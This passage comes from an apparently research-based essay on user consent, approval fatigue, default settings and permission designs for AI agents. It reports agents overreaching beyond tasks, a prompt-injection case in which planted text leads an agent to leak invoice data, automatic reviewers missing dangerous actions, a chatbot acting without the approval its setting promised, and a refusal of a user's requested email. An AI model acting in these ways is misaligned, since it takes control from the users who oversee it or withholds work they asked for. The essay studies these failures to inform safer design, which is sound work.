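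Many participants noticed the unnecessary data. In the questions with only necessary data, 32% of participants never chose "never share". In the questions with unnecessary data, only 21.2% never chose it, even though they had five chances to refuse instead of fifteen. The proportion who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%. Wu and colleagues interpret this rise as caution, but it is weaker evidence because participants also had fewer chances to choose "always share".

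Noticing was far from universal. Wu and colleagues compared the decisions with what participants themselves thought the task required:

| Did the task need the data? | Did the participant think so? | Always share | Share this time | Refuse this time | Never share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 41.8% | 47.1% | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| Yes | No | 31.1% | 36.0% | 15.2% | 17.7% |
| No | Yes | 30.2% | 48.2% | 12.0% | 9.5% |
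| No | No | 16.6% | 21.0% | 21.1% | 41.4% |

When participants wrongly thought the data were needed, they shared them about 78% of the time. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that many people believe the agent even when it is wrong. Some participants may instead have disagreed with the answer key, since people can reasonably differ about what a travel booking requires. The bottom row is harder to explain this way, because participants had correctly judged the data unnecessary and still agreed to share them 37.6% of the time, often permanently.

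Across the whole experiment, 97% of participants shared something unnecessary at least once, and none matched the answer key on every item. Participants also withheld data that a task needed, including social security numbers in 46.3% of cases and passport details in 54.0%. Wu and colleagues count this as an error called under-permissioning. In terms of consent it is not an error, because a person may refuse to hand over a passport number and accept that the booking will fail.

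Participants' choices varied most visibly by area of life. They chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment requests and 22.2% of financial ones. Choices also varied within an area. For travel, people gave permanent access to calendar data 43.9% of the time but to files in a cloud drive only 17.8% of the time, because the drive held passport scans and visa records. People under 25 chose "always share" more often than those over 55 (35.0% against 25.5%), as did people who knew AI tools well compared with those who didn't. People with more education granted less access, and men and women hardly differed. The most privacy-conscious participants were the most likely to choose "never share".

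Participants had no real data at stake, which may have made them more willing to grant permissions. But the researchers had also primed them and warned them at every request that the agent might be asking for too much, a reminder few people get when setting up an agent at home.

Because people's choices were fairly consistent, Wu and colleagues also built a program to predict them from a person's earlier answers and those of similar people. It matched the participant's own standing decision 85.1% of the time, but it would have allowed 15.2% of the requests that participants had refused. It was right 94.4% of the time on the quarter of requests where it was most confident. Even a perfect prediction shows only that the user would have said yes. Medical ethicists have the same dispute over "presumed consent" to organ donation, which critics call a fiction when the donor never agreed. A user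 who knowingly switches such a program on has at least consented to having it answer for them.

### Actions chosen after the grant

An agent works out its steps as it goes, so even a well-informed user can't know, when clicking Allow, what it will do. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes a system for authorizing agents, treats listing every permitted operation in advance as infeasible. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that gives a restaurant the user's address while trying to book a table. The booking fails and the agent tries another restaurant, but the first already has the address. The user asked for a dinner reservation and had no reason to think about what a failed attempt might disclose.

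Better explanations may not solve this. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) describes a "transparency paradox" in which a notice simple enough to read leaves out details that matter, but including them would confuse even sophisticated users. The paper adds that a notice can't disclose in advance uses that nobody has thought of yet. Solove, who has studied privacy for more than 25 years, says he can't confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell.

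Both arguments concern companies that collect data for their own purposes. An agent is supposed to work for the user, so the user is more likely to welcome a use they didn't foresee, but such uses are still hard to describe in advance. If the description is "find last year's invoices in my mail", the user knows what they are permitting, and it doesn't include searching medical correspondence. But "use my computer to help me" covers nearly everything, and the user learns almost nothing from it about what the agent will do.

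### Other people's messages

A user who gives an agent access to their mailbox can accept the risk to their own messages, but the mailbox also holds messages from people who haven't consented, such as a friend who wrote about a divorce. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* raises the question of whose consent should govern effects on people who never dealt with the agent. Barocas and Nissenbaum identified an older version of the problem, in which a company uses what a few people disclose to guess the same things about everyone who resembles them. An agent doesn't need to guess, because it can read the friend's message.

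A user doesn't need every correspondent's approval before letting an agent read their email. People who send email know that the recipient may quote it, file it or have an assistant read it, and spam filters have been scanning it for decades. Sorting messages on the recipient's own machine seems within what a sender should expect. It is less clear that a sender should expect the text to be sent to another company's servers or exposed to prompt injection. The recipient's permission carries less weight the more confidential the message is. By clicking Allow, users may give up their own right to complain if something goes wrong, but they can't give up the sender's, and the sender may bear much of the harm.

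### Employees, lawyers and open-ended authority

The best reply to these doubts is that people often give valid consent to actions they don't know about in advance. A client hires a lawyer to settle a dispute without approving each letter. A shop owner gives a manager the keys, the till and the authority to order stock. If consent required knowing every action in advance, people could not delegate work like this. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) makes the related point that institutions commonly delegate by approving rules instead of individual actions.

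The reply counts against the claim that a user must foresee each step, but it does less to defend a grant with no limits, because a role normally limits even open-ended authority. The manager may choose the supplier but may not sell the building, and the manager and the employer both know this without writing it down. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which discusses agents that use people's online accounts, includes such limits in its definition. The authority must be revocable and limited in scope, and the agent must act as the user's representative without replacing the user as account holder.

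*Toward a Science of Intent* turns the idea of a role into a formal "delegation envelope". An action *a* lies inside the envelope if it passes four tests, covering its meaning, the evidence for it, the procedure and the institution's rules. The agent may act alone inside the envelope, must ask at its edge, and must refuse or refer the matter upward outside it. Since software often can't be sure whether an action passes, a second version sets a threshold:

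Pr(*a* passes all four tests) ≥ α(R(*a*))

The required probability α never falls as the severity of the action, R(*a*), rises. To use made-up numbers, an agent might need to be 80% sure that moving a file fits the user's wishes, but 99.9% sure before deleting one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly accepts standing permissions for routine tasks that are low-stakes and easy to reverse. Either scheme would give a user something definite to consent to, but both rely on the software to judge its own certainty and the stakes correctly, and agents have made mistakes in these judgments.

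Agents also differ from lawyers in that prompt injection can make them mistake someone else's text for their user's instructions. A lawyer wouldn't confuse the other side's letter with the client's instructions. Lawyers also owe professional duties and can lose their licence. Medicine has similar protections beyond the consent form. Barocas and Nissenbaum note that experts and review boards have already judged an unusual or risky procedure before a patient is offered it, so the "individual's signature is not the sole gatekeeper of welfare". Even with these protections, bioethicists usually disapprove of patients giving doctors carte blanche. A home user who gives an agent carte blanche typically has no review board, and no professional body to complain to.

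Solove argues that consent of this quality should not be treated as all or nothing. He calls most privacy consent "murky" and thinks it should grant only a weak, restricted licence. Anyone relying on it would have duties to obtain it appropriately, respect reasonable expectations, be loyal, and avoid unreasonable risk. This could be paternalistic, since people like Yegge want to take risks and know what they are doing. Solove doesn't want to abolish consent, because he accepts that autonomy requires some freedom to make poor choices. He wrote about companies collecting personal data, but the idea suits agents well, because a hurried click can then authorize the invoice job without authorizing everything the permission makes technically possible.

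### Three grants

A novice might install an agent by copying each step in a video, including when the presenter turns on Full Disk Access and says that the agent won't work properly without it. The novice does this freely and deliberately, but understands it as part of the installation. Relying on an expert can be a good way to decide, and many patients ask their doctors to choose for them. But the presenter has never seen the novice's computer and has no duty to them. The novice has probably consented to the agent doing the kind of job shown in the video, but hardly at all to it reading private messages.

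Even informed consent can have defects that a better permission screen would not fix. Suppose an accountant gives an agent access to a folder of client tax records. She has read the documentation, knows about prompt injection and has limited the agent to that folder. Her decision is informed, specific and revocable, but it may not be valid consent to the use of the records, because they belong to clients who supplied them so that her firm could prepare their taxes. Whether an outside company's agent may process them depends on what the firm told the clients and what the firm allows. Her own agreement is also less voluntary if her manager has told her to use the agent or fall behind her colleagues.

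The last grant was sound when the user made it. In March, someone planning a wedding let an agent read and send mail so that it could deal with caterers. By October the wedding is over and the user has forgotten the connection, but the agent still has access to the mailbox. Forgetting a permission doesn't usually cancel it, but this one was given for a purpose that has ended. The agent may also have gained new tools since March, so it can do more with the same access. Michael and Roesner found that most commercial agents let users edit or withdraw earlier permissions, while few of the research systems they surveyed do. That option is of little use to someone who doesn't remember granting access. If the agent answers a caterer's email in October, it is acting on a permission given for a different situation. The user could have prevented this by setting an end date in March, if the product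 had offered one.

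## Repeated requests and approval fatigue

A permission that never expires can outlast the task it was granted for, as in the wedding example. An agent that asks before every action avoids this problem because each approval covers only one step. But this protects users only if they still read the requests after approving dozens of them. There is good evidence that many don't, though the reasons are less clear. Claude Code users approve 93% of requests, but that figure is weak evidence of whether they read them.

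### Habit, fatigue and earned trust

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention to permission requests as they pile up. Habituation contributes to it, and so does the tiredness of making one small decision after another. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) uses an old definition of habituation from psychology, "decreased response to repeated stimulation". The brain compares each new warning with its memory of earlier ones, and if they match, the person pays less attention without deciding to. Attention partly recovers after a rest, and changing the warning's appearance can bring some of it back.

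People may also approve quickly because the agent has earned their trust. A user who has watched an agent run the same test command 200 times without trouble has little reason to study the next request for it. That trust should not extend to a command that deletes a database, and it should fall when the agent makes a mistake. A habituated user, by contrast, approves both commands without scrutiny. The two users' approval logs look the same until something unusual happens.

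Most people probably skip checks sometimes by choice and sometimes without noticing. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted its output without checking. One said they examined a system's work at first and then decided, "I can offload this. Let it do it." Another said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." A third started checking again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

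Users who base their trust in an agent on its results can count only the failures they notice, so if they miss some, they will underestimate how often it fails. Dissanayake and colleagues then gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a hidden defect, and sometimes visibly failed. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, while remaining highly confident.

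### Older evidence from security warnings

Researchers studied habituation to security warnings long before AI agents existed. Vance and colleagues list several earlier experiments. In a 2013 experiment, people saw the same message many times in quick succession, and only 14% immediately noticed when its contents changed. In a 2012 laboratory study, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and more than half of those later blamed their daily exposure to warnings.

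Vance and colleagues then followed people for longer, using brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention to warnings fell over time and recovered only partly between days. In a three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their phones heeded permission warnings less and less. The warnings appeared as people installed apps, so seeing many in a single sitting can't explain the decline. Warnings that kept changing their appearance lost much less of their effect.

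Coding agents ask much more often than that. According to Zhong and colleagues, some users turn off approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 80 of the 290 misuse reports they collected, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In another 31 reports, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

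### A 93% approval rate

Anthropic reported the 93% figure in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), while explaining how constant requests lead people to stop paying close attention. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), it raised the figure to 97% and took this as a sign that many users click through reflexively.

The August article also concedes that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful person would approve nearly all of them too. An overall approval rate therefore means little unless we also know how often people approve requests they should refuse and how common those requests are. No one has published how common they are in Claude Code, but Yan used a simulation to measure how often people approve them.

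### Yan's three designs

In Yan's simulated day of email, travel and errands, 11 of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport, and the other seven were overreach. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, handled permission in one of three ways:

- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people had a model review the actions. It allowed eight and passed the other ten to the participant.
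- 35 people wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Total time spent on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

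The participants who had written their rules calmly in advance blocked the least overreach, because most of their rules left the decision for later. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules sent 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions back to the participants, who approved 133 of them by hand. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow", so 148 went ahead in total.

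Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision and does not itself limit the agent, though it sounds like a cautious middle setting. For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked two instances of overreach and no useful action. They could not have known this when they wrote the rule, and it was reasonable to keep their options open.

The 53.9% figure for model review also measures human decisions, because the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants. A worse model would have allowed some of them without human review.

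The approvals for each overreach action show that people weren't clicking at random:

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Model review | Standing rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
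| Post publicly about the trip | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

In the group that answered every request, 88.2% allowed the phone call but only 20.6% allowed the public post. Most of them must have been reading the requests, because someone who approves without reading would allow the post as readily as the call. Many probably approved the call because they liked the idea, even though nobody had asked for it. Excluding the call, the group approved about 32% of the overreaching actions.

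It isn't clear why people with standing rules approved more requests. Selection explains part of it, since anyone who had written "never" for private information received no request about it, leaving the more permissive participants to answer. But selection can't explain all of it, because 19 of the 35 people with standing rules (54%) let the agent read private messages, counting the two whose rules allowed it automatically, compared with 35% of those asked to approve every action.

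Some of these approvals also contradicted what participants had said before the task. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule asked participants to approve an overreach action they had earlier said the agent should never take, and they approved 24 of them. Du's one-time survey of OpenClaw users couldn't detect this kind of difference between what people plan and what they do. These approvals could be lapses, or seeing the actual case may have given participants a good reason to change their minds.

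No real money or messages were at stake in the experiment. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, but later recruited extra participants only for standing rules, to bring that group closer in size to the others. The result was similar in the original random sample, though only 16 people there had standing rules. After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action, and this difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The 14.5-point difference between standing rules and model review did not, so the evidence that standing rules block less overreach than model review is weaker.

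The experiment also provides little evidence about fatigue, because participants took only about 11 minutes on average to finish the whole study. Those who answered all 18 requests approved 40.3% of the overreach before they had time to tire.

### Working out what 93% means

Yan's figures make it possible to estimate the overall approval rate when overreach is rarer than it was in the simulation. In the group that approved every action, people allowed 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the overreach. If *p* is the share of requests that are overreach, the overall approval rate is:

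(1 − *p*) × 94.1% + *p* × 40.3%

| Share of requests that are overreach | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|
| 7 in 18, as in the simulation | 73.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 88.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 93.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94.0% |

The people in each row are equally careful. If 1 request in 100 were overreach, they would approve 93.6% of all requests, almost exactly Anthropic's figure, while blocking most of the overreach. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%, and someone who never read the requests would approve 100%. So a high approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention.

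Yan's participants could not have matched the newer approval rate of 97%, because they refused 5.9% of the required actions. But programmers know their own commands better and may refuse fewer harmless ones. If they refused 2% of those, and refused overreaching actions at the same rate as Yan's participants, they would approve 97.4% overall.

A serious objection to this calculation is that people may become worse at catching overreach when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of missed targets rose four-fold when targets fell from 50% of trials to 1%. The effect also appears in trained radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence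 effect*, put the rate of targets well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

Reading a permission request is different from searching an image, but the same thing could plausibly happen. Suppose that once overreach became rare, people approved about 81% of it, twice the original share. They would then block less than a fifth of it, but their overall approval rate would rise only from 93.6% to 94.0%. Because the overall rate changes so little even when people block much less overreach, it can't rule out inattention either.

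### When the request leaves out the danger

People can also approve a dangerous request because it doesn't contain the information they need. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who wants an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, so even an alert user couldn't spot the problem from the request.

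To test how much this matters, Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
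| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Fatigue is unlikely to explain the first row, because nobody answered more than 12 requests. Missing information is a better explanation, since volunteers approved unsafe requests less often when the prompts gave them more information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The volunteers were unpaid and recruited through social media, so they may not resemble people who use agents every day.

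If users rarely learn anything useful from reading a request, skipping it is fairly sensible, though it will look like fatigue to an observer. But better prompts take longer to answer. At these speeds, someone answering 100 requests a day would spend about 27 minutes with the short descriptions or 55 minutes with the fullest arrangement. A prompt that people read carefully in a 20-minute experiment might well tire them within a week.

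These results are another reason to doubt approval rates. If 1 request in 100 were unsafe, people who saw the short description would approve about 91% of all requests, and people who saw the fullest prompt would approve about 85%. Nearly all of that difference would come from the second group refusing more legitimate requests.

### Testing attention with a dangerous command

Planting a dangerous request and seeing who refuses it is a better test than counting approvals. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor to work in a special coding environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

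This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue with an agent, because fatigue should reduce attention in this way as requests accumulate. It isn't conclusive, since 50 harmless requests could also lead testers to trust the agent too much, and that could produce the same decline. And unless the dangerous command appeared at a random point, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been faster clickers from the start.

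The early figure is at least as worrying as the decline, because five in six testers approved the dangerous command before they had much time to get tired. Some may have cared less because it wasn't their code or their computer. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment to explain why it was replacing manual approval with automatic review. Programmers working on their own machines may well do better than 13.6%, but manual approval would be a reliable safeguard only if they did much better.

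The same article has some evidence that users haven't stopped reading altogether. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. People often reject a plan because they want a different approach, so the gap is not a direct measure of how alert they are to danger. But it does suggest that they pay attention when their answer affects the result.

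Frequent requests can also push people into granting broader permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run some shell commands without asking. For 5% of users, the rule covered every shell command. Another 43% had allowed all commands for a programming language such as Python. Anthropic considers this essentially equivalent to allowing every shell command, because a program in that language can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. Some of these users will have wanted the agent to have that freedom anyway, but being asked too often gives the others a reason to turn off the requests permanently.

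### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions use full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. The share is over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for those with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

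Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as growing trust. It interprets the interruptions as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. Some of this trust may be justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

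Fatigue could produce the same rise, because people who are sick of approval requests also turn them off. The interruptions somewhat support Anthropic's interpretation, but part of the increase in interruptions is automatic, since someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt. Most interruptions also don't seem to be about danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Interrupting also comes too late for an action that can't be undone, and it may not work at all, as Summer Yue found.

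Two more reasons call for caution. People who reach 750 sessions have found the tool worth using that often and may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic also notes that manual approval was the default at the time, so some users may simply have adjusted the product to their taste. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference.

Researchers should be able to separate the explanations by looking at what users do after a break or after the agent makes a bad mistake. Habituated users should become somewhat more attentive after a few weeks away, whereas users with well-founded trust should go back to supervising the agent more closely after it damages something. Anthropic can link a user's sessions over time, so it could look for both patterns.

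### Automatic review

If people can't read every request carefully, another model can review some of them. Anthropic calls its version auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by 12 November 2026.

According to Anthropic's March article, auto mode lets the agent read files and search text without review, because these actions don't change anything. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which programmers can usually reverse. A model reviews most other actions, including shell commands and anything that reaches the internet. Auto mode also suspends the broad rules that users have written to avoid being asked, because these would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.

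The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the actions the agent wants to take. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve something, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. A quick first check approves or flags each action, and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons through that action before deciding. When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

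Anthropic tested this process on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Error | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent going too far | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is a rough estimate because it rests on only 52 real cases, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved, which is the same problem as treating a click on Allow as consent to everything that follows. For example, a user who asks the agent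 to "clean up" some proposed changes may not mean that it can overwrite the project's shared history.

The error rate also depends heavily on the task. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions. They don't think this contradicts Anthropic's results, because the workloads differ.

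Whether auto mode makes someone safer depends on how carefully they checked actions before. In March, Anthropic called it a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who approved every action carefully. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended running it in isolated environments. By August, the company was comparing auto mode with typical users instead. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had planted for 1,053 testers. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers caught six that it missed.

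Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The firm Trajectory Labs separately tested prompt injection against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. Willison would love to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem for Claude Code users, but he wants more independent confirmation.

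If automatic review blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. These requests deserve more scrutiny than ordinary ones because they follow repeated blocks. In Yan's experiment, the people with model review knew that the agent would ask when it was unsure, and seven of the ten requests they received were overreach. They still approved 46.1% of the overreach, slightly more than the people who had to answer all 18 requests.

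## Default settings and the design of the permission screen

In early 2026, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve most commands by hand. By mid-November, Anthropic had switched the default to automatic review. This changed how closely many people supervise their agents, and most of them probably made no decision about it.

An agent has default settings for which files it can open, its approval mode, and how long a permission lasts. The wedding planner's agent could still read the mailbox in October because access continued by default until someone ended it. Even a screen that offers a choice often highlights a default button, which the Return key presses.

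Psychologists have three main explanations for why people stay with defaults. The simplest is that changing a setting takes effort, because users have to find it, work out what it does, and reverse the change if it was a mistake.

People may also take a default as a recommendation. A user who doesn't know what a sandbox is can reasonably assume that the vendor would have turned it on if it mattered.

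The remaining explanation is that people dislike losing something more than they enjoy gaining it, so they keep whatever they start with. If an agent can open every file from the first day, its user will see a later limit of one folder as a loss. A user whose agent starts with one folder is more likely to consider whether adding a second is worth the risk.

A simpler settings page would help if users keep the default permissions because changing them takes effort, but it would do little if they see the defaults as good advice from the vendor.

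### Forced choices and manipulative design

In a forced choice, no option is preselected or highlighted, and the product stops until the user picks one. An agent that asks before every action comes close to forcing choices all day. An answer is better evidence of consent than an untouched setting, because the user at least had to act, but too many questions cause approval fatigue. Vendors therefore can't avoid the problem by abolishing defaults, since an agent that takes hundreds of steps needs some rule for the steps it doesn't ask the user about.

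Manipulative design, which many designers call "dark patterns", steers people by hiding options, creating false impressions or wearing them down. A permission screen might have a large blue Allow button and hide the option to refuse behind a link labelled "More options". It might reappear every hour until the user gives in.

A default can strongly influence users without being manipulative. A rough test is whether the design would still work if the vendor explained the reason for it. If a vendor told users that the agent starts with access to one folder because its mistakes can be permanent, most people would probably leave the setting alone. If it told them that the option to refuse was on a second screen because fewer people would find it there, they would look for it. The test doesn't require knowing the designer's intent, which outsiders rarely know.

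Some cases pass the test but are still bad for users. Suppose an agent starts with full access, and the vendor truthfully says beside the setting that most customers find it more useful that way. A novice will take this as advice, but the vendor may earn more the more the agent does. The vendor hasn't tricked anyone, but it has given poor advice to people who had little choice but to trust it.

### How much defaults change other choices

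In the best-known experiment on privacy defaults, described in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) asked people online whether they wanted to hear about more health surveys. About 48% agreed to further contact when they had to tick a box marked "Notify me" to accept, compared with about 96% when they had to tick a box marked "Do NOT notify me" to refuse. The wording changed along with the default, so the default may not account for the whole difference.

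Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 default studies with 73,675 participants in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*. On average, making an option the default shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. A standard conversion turns this into odds for a yes-or-no choice:

odds ratio = exp(π × 0.68 / √3) ≈ 3.4

If 50% of people would choose an option when it isn't the default, about 77% would choose it when it is. For an option that 10% would otherwise choose, the share would rise to about 28%. These figures are based on an average, and the effect varied a lot between studies. Several found no significant effect, and in two the default made people less likely to choose the option. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs, which suggests that effort is only part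 of the explanation.

The layout of the screen also affects what people agree to. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) showed 40 people various cookie-consent notices as they browsed the web. Removing the button for refusing everything from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. It made no difference whether the notice was a banner or blocked the whole page. The sample was small, but a vendor makes a very similar choice when it decides whether to put "one folder only" next to Allow or three menus away.

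None of these experiments involved AI agents, and there are reasons to expect different results with agents. Visitors usually lose nothing by refusing cookies, whereas an agent without enough access fails at its task, which reminds the user that broader access exists. Users might therefore keep a cautious default only until the first failed task. Defaults could also have a larger effect with agents than with other software, because most people know less about Full Disk Access than about survey emails and so have more reason to rely on the vendor's choice.

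The limited evidence on agents suggests that some users abandon a cautious default. Claude Code users often turned on full automatic approval while manual approval was still the default. But it is impossible to tell from Anthropic's figures how many more would have used automatic approval if it had been the default. To measure that, a vendor would have to randomly assign new users different defaults and compare their settings and losses a few months later. Vendors routinely test sign-up pages this way, but none seems to have published such a test for an agent's permissions.

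### What agents do if the user changes nothing

Michael and Roesner examined permission systems that researchers had proposed and then what commercial agents actually did. They reviewed 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users have their own rules. Twelve try to spare people the work of setting permissions. Six of those accept instructions in ordinary language, five predict suitable rules from the user's request or the situation, and one predicts them from the user's earlier decisions. Eleven of the 21 write their rules in a formal notation or base them on mathematical methods. Twelve of the 21 enforce the rules with ordinary code or by asking the user, without relying on an AI model's judgment.

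No system fully achieves all three aims. Only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. All but one assume that the agent's provider is benign. This literature is therefore not much help to a user who worries that the vendor benefits from broad access.

Michael and Roesner set up each commercial agent with a new account in a clean environment. They connected a Gmail account made for the experiment or opened a local folder, then gave the agent tasks under each available setting. Afterward, they withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent had lost access. They did most of this in May and June 2026, and some details may have changed since. The table also includes Claude Code as it stood in November.

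| Agent | If the user changes nothing | How the user widens it | How the user takes it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Asks before using a connected tool, but sometimes approves the action itself | Sets the tool to "Always allow" | Sets it to "Blocked" or disconnects it |
| Claude Cowork | Asks for permissions, such as deleting files in a folder | Approves the request | Can't within the app |
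| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asks before every action that a permission covers | No way found | Disconnects the account |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Acts in a remote browser without asking | Nothing to widen | No permission settings found |
| Codex | Asks the user | Turns on automatic review for the session | Turns it off at any time |
| Claude Code | A model reviews most actions | Turns off the checks | Changes the mode |

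Michael and Roesner conclude that the five agents they tried tend either to interrupt the user constantly or to rely on automatic review that the user can hardly see or control. ChatGPT does both, depending on the mode. In chat mode, it required explicit approval for each action, which the user could not grant in advance. In agent mode, it opened Gmail and took other actions that would have needed approval in chat mode.

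Automatic review can also stop an agent from doing what the user asked. When Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send an email that looked like a prompt injection, it refused and cited OpenAI's safety checks.

The Claude chatbot's middle setting, "Needs approval", didn't always make it ask for approval. Michael and Roesner chose this setting for creating email drafts, but Claude created a draft without asking. The browser's log listed the action as needing no approval. When they asked why, Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from their request. They got the same result on at least three occasions in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

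An unsent draft is almost harmless, and someone who asks for one has arguably already agreed to it. The problem is that the label "Needs approval" leads a person who picks it to believe that nothing will happen without a click, and they may connect a more sensitive account as a result. Michael and Roesner found no way to turn off this automatic approval while still letting Claude use the tool. The setting also fails the explanation test, since a user who knew how it worked might well choose "Blocked" for the actions that matter most.

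Claude Cowork's permission screen for deleting files gave the impression that starting a new task would end the permission. A new session did start without it, but the old session stayed in the app's history and could still delete files if the user reopened it. Michael and Roesner found no permanent fix except using the operating system's own controls, where those existed, or uninstalling the app. Consent is supposed to be revocable, but users who granted this permission with one click could revoke it only if they knew that the old session still had it.

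Michael and Roesner found these two faults by trying out the products. Someone comparing the agents from their settings screens alone would have rated both controls as better than they were. Anthropic is not the only vendor with such faults. Michael and Roesner cite Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents, which also found deceptive or missing options for withdrawing permission.

Codex's automatic review is easier to understand, because it is off by default and has a visible switch. But the switch covers every tool in the session, so users can't choose automatic review for reading files and still approve every email themselves.

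### Apple's warning about Full Disk Access

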